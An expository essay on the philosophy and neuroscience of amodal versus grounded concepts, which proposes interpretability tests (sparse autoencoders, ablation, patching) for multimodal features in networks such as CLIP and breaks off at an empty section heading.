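# Multimodal and multilingual features as evidence for amodal concepts in neural networks

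## What it means for a concept to be amodal

An amodal concept is stored in a different format, or code, from those the mind uses for perceiving and acting. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades over whether human concepts are amodal. The main alternative is grounded cognition, a family of views on which concepts consist wholly or partly of reused perceptual, motor and emotional states. Artificial neural networks have become relevant to the debate because some of their internal units respond to the same subject across very different inputs.

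A well-known example comes from CLIP, a network that relates images to text. OpenAI, which announced CLIP in early 2021, reports that one unit in the network responds to a picture of a spider, a picture of the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, named such units after cells in the human brain that respond to a similar range of things. The unit cannot be tracking a single visual shape, because a photograph of a spider and the printed word have almost nothing in common visually. This leaves open whether the network holds something like the concept SPIDER (capitals mark concepts) in a code separate from those for pictures and words, or whether the unit only links the two.

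What it means for a concept to be amodal depends on what a concept is. Raia (2023), in *An analysis of conceptual ambiguities in the debate*, adopts the usual psychological definition: a concept is a body of knowledge about a category, which a person keeps in long-term memory and uses in higher cognition. Philosophers often use the word for a mind-independent entity that is part of what people believe and desire. Such an entity has no format, and Martínez Manrique (2024), in *The Amodality of Language*, notes that the dispute over whether concepts are amodal mostly disappears under this definition.

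### Format, content and origin

Arguments about the format of concepts are easily confused with arguments about their content and their origin. "Seven", "7" and "VII" have the same content, the number they stand for, but differ in format. A chalked 7 and a printed 7 have the same content and format, and differ only in their vehicles, the physical states that carry the content. In a brain the vehicle is a pattern of neural firing, and in an artificial network it is a pattern of activation.

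A modality is a channel of input or output with its own kind of signal, such as vision, hearing, touch or written text. "Multimodal" describes anything that responds to or combines more than one modality, whatever its format, while "amodal" means that the format itself is not tied to any modality.

Disputes about content concern what makes a state stand for one thing, or for anything at all. The best-known statement of the difficulty is Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). In his example, someone with no first language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to other entries, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad argued that a computer that manipulates symbols by their shapes is in the same position, and that whatever meaning its symbols have comes from the people who read them.

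Harnad's remedy was to keep the symbols and tie the elementary ones to the senses. Analog copies of sensory input would let a system tell two horses apart. Feature detectors, which a neural network might learn, would pick out horses by the features that distinguish them from everything else, and the symbol "horse" would name whatever the detectors pick out.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, extend Harnad's symbol grounding problem to language models, which compute over lists of numbers where older systems used symbols. They argue that a model trained only on text can refer to things in the world, and that training on images does not guarantee reference. Their argument concerns grounding in Harnad's sense, which is the connection between a representation and its referent, whereas grounded cognition is a thesis about what concepts consist of. Harnad himself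 proposed attaching arbitrary names to sensory detectors, so seeking grounding in his sense does not require giving up symbols.

Whether a concept is amodal is a separate question from whether it is innate or learned. Innateness fits naturally with amodal symbols, and learning with perceptual formats, but Martínez Manrique describes views that pair them the other way. On Martínez Manrique's reading, Locke derived every concept from perception but thought abstraction produced an amodal representation. The psychologist Susan Carey holds that infants have innate, picture-like representations of objects, agents and approximate number. Similarly, knowing that a neural network learned everything from photographs, or from text, is not enough to tell what format its representations have.

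### Symbols and simulations

The amodal view took its modern form in the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975). Fodor argued that the best available psychological theories postulated a mental language, which gave good reason to believe in one (*The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The hypothesis holds that this language has a combinatorial syntax, with rules for building complex expressions from simple ones, and a compositional semantics, in which the meaning of the whole depends on its parts and their arrangement (*The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) distinguished classical theories of the mind from neural-network theories by the classical theories' commitment to such structure.

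The amodal view is attractive because it can explain two features of thought. Anyone who can think that the spider bit the cat can also think that the cat bit the spider, and there seems to be no longest thought. Both follow if thoughts are strings of reusable parts. Parts that carry no perceptual detail can be recombined freely, so amodalists take the symbols to be arbitrary, as words are. As Barsalou (1999) explains in *Perceptual symbol systems*, the mental symbol for a chair then resembles a perceived chair no more than the word "chair" does, and the symbols for blue and green need not be more alike than those for blue and red. A step called transduction converts the perceptual signal into these symbols, and thinking then operates on the symbols alone.

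Barsalou rejects this picture. He objects that nobody has explained how transduction works or found evidence of it in the brain, and that the resulting symbols face Harnad's symbol grounding problem. A defender can link each symbol to perceptual memories, so that the symbol for a dog calls up remembered dogs. But the memories could then represent dogs on their own, so Barsalou asks why the system needs the symbol.

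Raia reports a reply to the grounding objection. A symbol can map systematically onto its referent without resembling it, and perceptual representations are themselves highly abstracted from the world even at early stages, so a perceptual format does not make reference any easier to explain. This seems right about reference, but it does not address the redundancy objection, which amodalists answer by pointing to recombination.

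Barsalou therefore had to show that perceptual materials could recombine too. Raia illustrates the theory with the concept HAMMER. When someone uses a hammer, neurons in visual areas respond to its shape, others in auditory areas to the bang, and others in motor and touch areas to the grip and the swing. Selective attention picks out some of these components, and association areas, which link the sensory and motor areas, record their pattern of activity. Each record is a perceptual symbol, a partial trace of a neural state that need not become a conscious image. Over many encounters, the records gather into a common frame.

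When the person later hears the word "hammer", association areas partly reactivate the sensory and motor areas, too weakly to move the arm. Barsalou calls this partial re-enactment a simulation. The concept HAMMER is a simulator, which consists of the frame and its capacity to generate endless simulations. The person may simulate a claw hammer pulling a nail on one occasion and a mallet hitting a tent peg on another. The simulator is also used to categorize objects. An object in view counts as a hammer if the simulator can produce a satisfactory simulation of it.

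Unlike a photo album, this kind of memory stores components. Separate traces of whiteness, cold and roundness might combine into the concept of a snowball, whereas a photograph of snow and a photograph of a ball do not. Components can also be generic. Barsalou imagines neurons that detect lines of any length or orientation, and others that detect corners of any angle. Three of each, suitably joined, would represent any triangle while remaining part of the visual system.

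In some of the experiments that Raia reviews, participants read that someone hammered a nail into the floor or into the wall, then saw a picture of a nail, either upright or sideways. They processed the picture faster when its orientation matched the sentence, and a later study found that the advantage persisted after 45 minutes. On Barsalou's theory, reading the sentence triggers a simulation of the nail in the orientation described. An amodalist can accept the result and say that the concept came first and the perceptual detail followed as a by-product.

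### Positions between the extremes

In *Coming of age*, Meteyard, Rodriguez Cuadrado and colleagues (2012) arrange theories of word meaning on a four-position scale of how far meaning depends on the brain's sensory and motor systems.

| Position | Format of concepts | Part played by sensory and motor areas |
|---|---|---|
| Unembodied | Amodal | None; damage there leaves concepts intact |
| Secondary embodiment | Amodal, with direct links to sensory and motor information | Supporting; damage there has minor effects |
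| Weak embodiment | At least partly sensory and motor, after some abstraction | Constitutive in part, chiefly in areas next to the primary cortices |
| Strong embodiment | Sensory and motor throughout | Constitutive, down to the primary cortices |

Meteyard and colleagues list latent semantic analysis among the unembodied theories. This method from the 1990s represents each word by a vector computed from the texts in which it occurs, and it resembles a language model more than anything else on their scale does. At the other end of the scale, strong embodiment holds that understanding a word uses the same neural machinery as doing or seeing what the word describes. Barsalou's 1999 theory has features of both weak and strong embodiment. Its stored traces are selective and schematic, which suggests the weak version, but it describes comprehension as something close to full re-enactment.

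The hub-and-spoke model, proposed by Karalyn Patterson, Timothy Rogers and colleagues, falls under secondary embodiment. The spokes are areas spread across the cortex that process particular kinds of attribute, such as how a thing looks or how one handles it. The hub lies in the anterior temporal lobes, towards the front of each side of the brain, and maps between the spokes. Its representations are amodal, though they derive from sensory and motor input. The evidence comes mainly from semantic dementia, a disease that damages this region and impairs patients' knowledge of what words and things mean. Magnetic stimulation of the region also suggests that it is involved in understanding both concrete and abstract words. Meteyard and colleagues are cautious about the location because the damage in semantic dementia can be diffuse and stimulation changes activity in connected regions.

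They reject both ends of the scale. Too many experiments find interactions between language and the sensory and motor systems for meaning to be wholly unembodied. Against strong embodiment, they cite a study in which merely recognising an action verb activated premotor areas, while the primary motor cortex became active only when participants deliberately imagined the action. Brain imaging is consistent with both secondary and weak embodiment. The two views differ on whether the sensory and motor activity is part of the concept or merely accompanies it, and detecting that activity in a brain scan does not show which view is right.

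### Neurons, directions and features

Artificial networks are easier to inspect than brains. An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function to produce its activation. A layer is a set of neurons that work in parallel on the output of earlier layers. Its activations for one input form a list of numbers called the activation vector. Training gradually adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance on its task.

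Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each into a vector and passes the vectors through many layers. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention carries information between positions in the text, so the vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. The usual training task is to predict the next token. As Coelho Mollo and Millière explain, tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with vectors close together.

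A network may devote one neuron to a subject, as CLIP seems to do for spiders, but it need not. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, yet they never found a San Francisco neuron. They suggested that the information might lie along a direction. A direction $d$ assigns a fixed weight to every neuron in a layer, and for an activation vector $x$ the sum

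$$x \cdot d = x_1d_1 + x_2d_2 + \dots + x_nd_n$$

measures how strongly the input registers along it. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

A layer has endlessly many directions, and most of them correspond to nothing a person could name. Researchers look for the useful ones with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites activation vectors in terms of a large learned dictionary, using only a few entries at a time. In the standard version an encoder computes

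$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e),$$

where the matrix $W_e$ and the vector $b_e$ are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $f$ is usually much longer than $x$. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector as $\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The sum, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises activity in the dictionary, so most entries of $f$ are zero for any given input.

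Each entry of $f$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ gives its direction in the model's activation space. To interpret a feature, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. If the top inputs are sentences about spiders in French, Korean and English, researchers label the feature "spider". This label is a hypothesis. The set of features found also depends partly on the tool, since a larger dictionary may split one broad feature into several narrow ones.

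### Why many inputs do not make a format amodal

The list of inputs that activate a unit does not establish what kind of code the unit belongs to, because both sides of the dispute about human concepts expect some cells to respond broadly. Suppose a brain cell fires at the sight of a hammer, at its bang and at its name. In the hub-and-spoke model, such a cell in the hub would carry part of an amodal concept. On Barsalou's theory, a cell in an association area could fire on the same three occasions because it helps to reactivate visual, auditory and motor traces. Barsalou quotes the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who describes such convergence zones as "uninformed as to the content" they help to reconstruct. Recording from the cell would therefore not distinguish the two theories.

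Defining amodality as breadth of response would also make it too easy to show that concepts are amodal. Raia points out that many representations that common sense counts as perceptual would then be amodal. Meteyard and colleagues mention neurons in the premotor cortex of monkeys that respond to movement, sight and touch, and that control movements in the space around the body. These neurons are multimodal, but they are poor candidates for words in a language of thought. Generality is not enough to make a representation amodal either, since Barsalou's triangle detectors are highly general but still visual.

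In later work that Martínez Manrique discusses, Barsalou sets two requirements for a genuine amodal symbol. Its relation to its category and to experience must be arbitrary, and it must be able to do conceptual work without perceptual support. Martínez Manrique doubts that arbitrariness separates the two camps but accepts the second requirement. Suppose the mind stores HORSE as an amodal node whose only effect is to trigger perceptual simulations. The amodal thesis would then be true of storage but would matter little, because the thinking would take place in the simulations. The range of inputs that activate CLIP's spider unit doesn't rule out that it is a node of this kind. That range is also narrower than it looks, because CLIP received the written word as an image.

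In the 1999 paper, Barsalou also argued that the internal units of many neural networks are arbitrary, and to that extent amodal, because training starts from small random weights and two networks can end up with quite different internal patterns for the same input. By that reasoning, a unit that detects only vertical edges in photographs would count as amodal just as much as the spider unit. But Barsalou made an exception for networks that use the same connections for both perception and knowledge. CLIP is arguably one of them, since it recognises spiders with the same layers that process the image. The argument from random weights would be much weaker if networks with different starting weights still came to arrange the same items in similar ways.

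## Tests that separate amodal from multimodal concepts

Psychologists have no agreed definition of a perceptual code, so it is hard to show that concepts use a different kind of code. Machery (2016), in *The amodal brain and the offloading hypothesis*, argues that research can proceed without a definition. Everyone accepts that certain brain areas, such as the primary visual cortex, are perceptual, and the rival theories predict different performance on particular tasks. Any one of these tests is open to dispute, but Machery thinks several supporting the same conclusion would be strong evidence.

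One test checks whether people slow down when they switch between senses. In experiments by Diane Pecher and colleagues, people judged whether properties applied to objects, and they answered faster when the previous question had concerned the same sense. For example, someone who has just confirmed that a blender is loud agrees more quickly that leaves rustle than that cranberries are tart. According to grounded theory, the first question activates the hearing system, which speeds up the answer to the next question about sound. Machery reasons that if switching senses doesn't slow people down, the task probably relies on amodal representations.

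Raia reports another explanation of the switching cost, from Max Louwerse and Louise Connell. "Loud" and "rustling" are closer to each other in language than either is to "tart", so a purely symbolic system that stored these connections would also process "rustling" faster after "loud" than after "tart". A switching cost is therefore weaker evidence for grounded cognition than it first seems, since a code with no perceptual format could appear to be organised by sense.

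### Number, action and blindness

Machery's best case of a task without switching costs is number estimation. People can glance at a cloud of dots, or listen to a rapid series of tones, and say roughly how many there were without counting. Their estimates follow Weber's law, which means that the spread of the guesses grows in proportion to the number:

$$\sigma = w\,n.$$

Here $n$ is the average guess, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the guesses, and $w$ is a constant. If $w$ were 0.2, guesses for 10 dots would typically be off by about 2, and those for 50 dots by about 10. The law holds for both sight and hearing. Two separate systems might both obey it by coincidence, but Machery finds it more plausible that one system handles both senses.

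Barth and colleagues tested this more directly by asking people to add their estimates. People added a set of dots to a sequence of tones about as well as they added two sets of dots. Newborns also match numbers across the senses. After hearing sequences of four sounds, two-day-old babies preferred to look at four objects rather than twelve. In adults, brain imaging shows that sets of objects and sequences of sounds produce very similar activity in a network that includes the right intraparietal sulcus, a fold towards the back of the brain.

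Studies of people blind from birth help test whether other concepts depend on vision. Marina Bedny and colleagues presented sighted people and people blind from birth with words that varied in how closely they were associated with motion. Brain activity was very similar in the two groups. If understanding "run" consisted partly of re-enacting the sight of someone running, the groups should have differed. Another study found that the brain network for thinking about other people's mental states is also similar in blind and sighted adults.

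A blind person still knows running from doing it and hearing it, so these results count specifically against visual simulation. Machery accepts that a defender of grounded cognition could appeal to the motor system instead, and responds by citing apraxia, a disorder in which patients lose the ability to use objects such as tools. Some of these patients can recognise tools they can no longer use, and other patients can use tools they fail to recognise. Knowing what a hammer is therefore doesn't seem to require being able to re-enact hammering. But the clinical evidence is mixed. Raia cites studies in which patients with Parkinson's disease or motor neuron disease had trouble with action words, although such deficits tend to be subtle.

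### What semantic dementia takes away

The theories predict different patterns of loss in semantic dementia, the disease that motivated the hub-and-spoke model. We can picture a person's knowledge as a grid, with a row for each kind of thing and a column for each sense. The row for dogs contains how dogs look, sound and smell, and how their fur feels. The column for vision contains how dogs, apples, hammers and everything else look.

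If concepts consist of traces spread across the sensory systems, knowledge from each sense has its own place in the brain. Damage to one place should then remove one kind of knowledge about every concept, so a patient might forget how everything looks but still know how dogs bark and how apples taste. If each concept is instead a single amodal representation, damage to the conceptual system should remove whole concepts, and a patient who lost DOG would no longer know how dogs look, sound or feel.

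When patients with semantic dementia lose knowledge of a particular thing, they lose its visual, auditory and tactile features together, but they may still know the same features of related things. Joseph McCaffrey and Machery called these deficits "modality-general, item-specific". The disease is especially informative because, until its last stages, it affects little besides knowledge of meaning.

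A deficit is better evidence than a brain scan because it shows what the lost knowledge depended on. The amodal and multimodal theories also predict different kinds of deficit, so we can test them without judging how severe a deficit should be.

A deficit that affects every sense is mainly evidence against strong embodiment. Under weak embodiment, concepts can draw on abstracted representations, and damage to those could also affect every sense. Markus Kiefer and Friedemann Pulvermüller propose that the anterior temporal lobe is a convergence zone, which guides the retrieval of sensory traces but doesn't store the knowledge. Damage there could stop a patient from retrieving anything they know about dogs while leaving the traces intact elsewhere. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to show that the traces were gone, or that no other route could reach them.

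A similar reply for number is that the estimation system might be perceptual without belonging to any one sense. Raia describes the philosopher Max Jones's argument that number estimation resembles detecting edges or faces. In macaques, the corresponding brain region contains neurons that respond selectively to particular numbers of items, and Weber's law is usually a mark of perception.

Machery concedes that the number experiments cannot distinguish a multimodal perceptual system from an amodal one. But he argues that explaining the results with a multimodal system weakens grounded theories' claim to simplicity. They were supposed to be simpler because they did without a separate amodal system, but they now need multimodal systems that behave like amodal ones. He adds that their defenders have not explained how an experiment could distinguish the two.

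Raia rejects the charge about simplicity. Each account proposes one system that takes input from several senses, and a grounded theorist could equally object that amodal systems mimic multimodal ones. Raia seems right that the number of systems favours neither side. The lack of an empirical difference between the two accounts is a more serious problem, and it affects amodalists just as much.

### By-products and offloading

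Amodalists also have to explain why thinking so often involves sensory and motor areas. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza suggest that activity spreads from an amodal concept to the systems connected with it. Activity spreads in a similar way in speech. People name a picture of a hammock faster when it appears with a picture of a hammer than with a picture of a button, because the sound of the unspoken word "hammer" becomes active and overlaps with "hammock". Researchers don't conclude from this that a word's meaning consists of its sound, and sensory and motor activity could likewise accompany a concept without being part of it.

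On the grounding by interaction view, sensory and motor information enriches a concept without being part of it. "The dog jumps over the chair" and "the dog walks under the chair" may call up different images, but DOG is the same concept in both. Someone who lost the images would still have the concept of a dog, though an impoverished one.

Meteyard and colleagues object that the comparison with speech is weak. They expect similar-sounding words to affect each other, but saying "hammer" doesn't require using a hammer, so the motor activity still needs explaining. Pulvermüller and colleagues also found that magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex affects how people process action words, which suggests that motor activity contributes to that processing. Mahon and Caramazza can reply that activity flows back from the motor system to the systems for words. Raia complains that a theory this flexible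 is compatible with any result.

According to Machery's offloading hypothesis, concepts are amodal, but people often use their perceptual and motor systems for part of a task. They may do this because the conceptual system lacks some perceptual detail, or because a perceptual shortcut is quick and reliable. For example, David Landy and Robert Goldstone showed that people solving an equation rely on simple visual cues in how it is written. Machery leaves open whether offloading is automatic or intentional, and whether people adjust it to suit the task.

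Raia, following the philosopher Sabrina Haimovici, points out that the hypothesis is hard to reconcile with Machery's own definition of a concept. Machery defines concepts as bodies of knowledge that people use by default in higher cognition. If people use perceptual knowledge by default in some conceptual tasks, that knowledge qualifies as part of the concept. Machery could answer that amodal knowledge comes to mind by default while context determines whether perceptual knowledge does, but Raia notes that this claim would need its own evidence.

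### Concept cells

The OpenAI researchers who described CLIP's spider unit compared it to a kind of human brain cell made famous by *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005). Quian Quiroga's team recorded from the medial temporal lobes of eight patients with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in place so that doctors could find where their seizures began. This region includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is important for memory.

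In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, and the researchers noted which pictures made a unit fire. A unit is either one neuron or a small group of neurons that the electrode could not separate. In a later session, they showed three to eight views of what each of those pictures showed. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these responded consistently to different views of the same person, landmark, animal or object.

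One unit in the hippocampus responded to all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It hardly responded to the other pictures, including those of Aniston with Brad Pitt. The researchers scored each unit by, in effect, the probability that a randomly chosen picture of its subject would produce a stronger response than a randomly chosen picture of anything else, so chance is 0.5. The Aniston unit scored 1.00, and the median for the 51 units was 0.94.

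Eight units also responded selectively to a written name. One responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to other images of Catwoman. Another responded to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The response to the temple matched the patient's belief about the building, but the two buildings also look somewhat alike.

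Pictures and written names both test a neuron only through vision. Later recordings added other senses. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a neuron that fired in response to pictures of Saddam Hussein, his written name and his name spoken by a synthetic voice. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* reports a neuron in the amygdala that responded to the smell of banana, a picture of one and the written word. Neurons that respond to both pictures and written names are also more common than the first recordings suggested. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 86 of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching written name.

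Even the most selective of these cells may not represent just one thing. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had about half an hour per session, so they could show only a tiny fraction of what a patient might recognise. They would have been very lucky to find so many cells that responded to what they showed if each cell responded to only one subject out of thousands, so they inferred that each probably responds to several. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, which looks more like a record of association than a symbol for one person.

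Quian Quiroga and colleagues thought the responses probably arose because patients had encountered different pictures and words associated with the same person. They also noted that people who lose parts of this region on both sides of the brain can generally still perceive pictures normally. Both observations are consistent with either account of these cells.

In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) recorded 61 concept neurons from twelve patients who were comparing pictures. Thirty-three of the neurons fired, after a delay, while the patient was looking at something other than the neuron's preferred subject, but only when the task required a comparison with that subject. These neurons respond both when their subject appears and when it becomes relevant to a task. An amodalist would expect the parts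 of a thought to behave this way, but a grounded theorist could say that the neurons were reactivating a perceptual memory for the comparison.

### Three criteria for a perceptual format

Raia argues that the two sides can keep reinterpreting each other's evidence because they lack a workable test for whether a representation is perceptual. Following Haimovici, Raia examines three candidate tests.

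The isomorphism criterion classes a representation as perceptual if its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents. On a map, for example, places further apart on the ground are further apart on the paper. Number estimation appears to use analogue representations, in which some internal quantity grows with the number of items. A grounded theorist can therefore call them perceptual, but Machery replies that many researchers regard them as amodal, and that analogue computers use such representations without perceiving anything. It is also unknown whether all perceptual representations are analogue. Barsalou sometimes means a different match, between a concept and the perceptual state that produced it, but researchers can only check for that if they already know which states are perceptual.

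Under the neural location criterion, a representation is perceptual if it occurs in a perceptual system. Most brain-imaging evidence relies on this criterion. Raia objects that it is circular, because researchers must know what makes a representation perceptual before they can say where the perceptual systems end. Machery makes a similar complaint and asks whether the tips of the temporal lobes belong to the visual system.

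Even if researchers agreed on which brain areas are active during a thought, they would still have to decide which activity is part of the concept and which only supports it. When someone thinks about a dog, sensory areas and the anterior temporal lobe may both be active. Given the same scan, Mahon and Caramazza would treat the sensory activity as secondary and Machery would treat it as offloading, while Kiefer and Pulvermüller would treat the temporal lobe activity as support.

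The input specificity criterion classes a representation as perceptual if it responds to one sense and as amodal if it responds alike to several. Concept cells count as amodal on this test, but so does almost any concept that has a name. For example, the numeral 3 and three apples can both bring THREE to mind. Grounded theorists accept this, so the test would make grounded cognition false by definition. A looser criterion that counts anything derived from the senses as perceptual has the opposite problem, because it would make almost all knowledge perceptual.

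### Supramodal cortex

The location criterion also assumes that the brain has areas devoted to particular senses. Ricciardi and Pietrini (2023), in *The supramodality "spillover" from neuroscience to cognitive sciences*, describe two decades of research that casts doubt on this. They call a brain network supramodal if it develops and works in people born without a given sense, and responds in much the same way in them as in everyone else.

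An area at the lower side of the brain, towards the back, responds when people see or touch objects. Rather than the object's shape, it might be responding to the thought of the object, or to a visual image prompted by touching it. Xu, Vignali and colleagues (2023) tested these explanations in *Similar object shape representation encoded in the inferolateral occipitotemporal cortex*. They compared representations of shape and of concepts in sighted people and in people who became blind early in life, who have no visual imagery. The area encoded shape similarly in both groups.

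Sighted people show similar effects, which suggests that blindness did not simply turn visual areas over to other senses. *Against cortical reorganisation* cites studies in which hMT+, an area known for processing visual motion, processed touch and sound in sighted people. Sighted people who had learned to read Braille by touch activated an area associated with reading by sight. Calzavarini, in *Commentary on Bence Nanay, Mental Imagery*, concludes that these regions perform the same function whichever sense supplies the input. On this view, it is a mistake to call hMT+ a visual area, because its function is to process motion.

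If hMT+ never depended on sight, activity there while someone reads the word "run" would not show that the reader was simulating the sight of running. The same reasoning weakens the argument from blindness, because blind and sighted readers could have similar brain activity if both were simulating motion in hMT+. Calzavarini develops this challenge in a paper that won a prize from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science. In its citation, *The BJPS Popper Prize 2025*, the society suggests that the whole debate over embodied concepts may rest on a misconception about what the brain can use to ground them.

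In *Rethinking modality-specificity in the cognitive neuroscience of concrete word meaning* (2023), Calzavarini called the data "certainly not conclusive". Critics also doubt that the idea extends to the primary sensory areas. In *Grounded cognition can be multimodal all the way down* (2024), Borghi, Mazzuca and colleagues reply that grounded cognition never required areas devoted to single senses. Their reply preserves the theory but gives up the claim that would have made it easiest to test.

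A brain region can respond to several senses but treat them differently. Ricciardi and Pietrini describe experiments in which sighted and blind people listed the properties of familiar objects. Across the whole network of active regions, concepts were organised the same way in sighted and blind people, and whether the words were heard or seen. When the researchers analysed regions separately, they found differences. The lateral occipital cortex, for instance, kept visual features of objects' form. Whether a representation looks independent of the senses can therefore depend on how much of the brain researchers analyse at once.

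### Modality as a matter of degree

Raia suggests asking how many perceptual and how many amodal properties a representation has, rather than whether it is perceptual or amodal. The number system obeys Weber's law and works largely on its own, as perceptual systems tend to. It also switches between sight and hearing with no apparent loss in performance, as an amodal system should. There may be nothing more to discover about whether it is perceptual or amodal.

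The philosopher Christian Michel, on whom Raia draws, bases a version of this view on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. In Michel's model, a concept is a network that runs from detailed sensory representations at the bottom to compressed ones at the top. How far down the network becomes active depends on the task. Someone checking whether an argument about dogs is logically valid may use only the top of the network and treat "dog" almost as a placeholder. Someone deciding whether a dog would fit through a cat flap may activate much more of it. The same concept therefore looks amodal in the first task and perceptual in the second.

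This explains why experiments on the same concept can give conflicting results, and why a finding about one task may not hold for another. But researchers can't place a representation on the scale without a shared definition of "perceptual", which Raia admits they still lack. The best available substitute is a set of separate measurements, each relevant to a different part of the dispute.

### Questions for a neural network

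Such measurements are much easier in an artificial network than in a brain. Researchers can record every unit, present any number of inputs and damage the network in one exact place, then undo the damage. Ablation and patching are especially useful interventions. In ablation, researchers switch off a feature and test what the network can no longer do. In patching, they replace an internal value with the value from another input and measure how the output changes.

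For a feature with direction $d$, scaled to length 1, ablation can replace the activation vector $x$ with

$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - (x \cdot d)\,d.$$

The input then no longer registers along $d$, and everything at right angles to $d$ stays the same. If $x'$ is the activation vector for a second input, patching the same feature gives

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x + (x' \cdot d - x \cdot d)\,d.$$

The network now processes the first input with the second input's value for that feature. With these tools, we can turn the human experiments into six questions.

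| Question | Test in a network | Closest human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature respond to a subject across inputs? | Present the subject as pictures, words and sounds, along with similar subjects as controls | Concept cells |
| Does one vehicle serve every input? | Check that the same neuron or direction is active each time | Number estimation by sight and hearing |
| Does ablation remove the subject for every input? | Switch the feature off and test each kind of input separately | Semantic dementia |
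| Can values be swapped between inputs? | Patch the value from a picture into the processing of a sentence, and the reverse | Adding dots to tones |
| Does information about the input channel remain? | Train a simple classifier to tell from the shared activations whether the input was a picture or text | Visual features in the lateral occipital cortex |
| Can the feature be recombined? | Test whether it keeps its meaning in new combinations and different roles | Comparisons by concept neurons |

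The first two questions can have different answers. A network might have one spider feature for photographs and another for text, and a researcher who labeled both "spider" could mistake them for a single feature. Tests also need controls, because a feature that responds to spiders in every medium may also respond to scorpions or Halloween, just as the Aniston neuron responded to Kudrow.

If ablating a feature leaves the network unable to recognize spiders in either pictures or text, the deficit spans both modalities, as it does in patients with semantic dementia. The network may still hold separate visual and textual information about spiders that the feature had only connected. Unlike neurologists, researchers can look for that information directly, by searching the ablated network for it or trying to activate it through another route.

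Patching tests whether values from different inputs are interchangeable. If the value from a photograph of a spider has the same effect in a sentence as the value from the word "spider", the later layers are treating the two as equivalent along that direction. The classifier tests for a trace in the wider representation that records whether the input was an image or text. Such a trace would not show that the format is perceptual, since a symbol can carry a tag recording its source. It would be stronger evidence of a perceptual format if removing it also disrupted the network's information about spiders.

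None of the first five tests shows whether a feature can function as amodalists say symbols do. To function that way, the spider feature has to contribute the same content when the spider bites the cat and when the cat bites the spider, while the network keeps track of which animal bit the other.

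## Multimodal neurons in CLIP

CLIP is a pair of networks that OpenAI trained together. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet to train the encoders, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Their first model learned to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow, so they switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its caption.

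Training minimises a contrastive loss, which falls as matching pairs become more similar than mismatched ones. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a batch of $N$ pairs with image embeddings $x_i$ and caption embeddings $y_i$, the loss for choosing captions is

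$$L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. A lower temperature $\tau$ makes small differences in similarity matter more. A second loss has the same form with images and captions swapped, and CLIP minimises the average of the two.

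Suppose a batch contains a photo of a spider and a photo of a dog, each with its caption, and the encoders produce these made-up similarities:

| | Spider caption | Dog caption |
|---|---|---|
| Spider photo | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Dog photo | 0.22 | 0.29 |

With $\tau = 0.1$, the spider photo's probability of getting its own caption is $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{2})$, or 0.73, so its loss is 0.31. The dog photo's probability is 0.67 and its loss is 0.40, so the average loss for choosing captions is 0.36. The same calculation down the columns gives the average loss for choosing images, also 0.36. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the two numbers on the diagonal relative to the others.

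At $\tau = 0.01$, the value CLIP reached by the end of training, the same four similarities give a loss below 0.001, so the task is almost solved even though the embeddings of a photo and its caption are still more than 70 degrees apart. The loss depends only on differences between similarities, so lowering all four by 0.2 would leave it unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't require a picture of a spider and the sentence about it to have the same embedding.

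Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to distinguish each image's correct caption from 32,767 wrong ones. The trained model can sort pictures into categories it was never explicitly taught by comparing each picture with captions that name the categories. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, it matched an earlier network that had learned from 1.28 million labelled examples.

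### Finding the neurons

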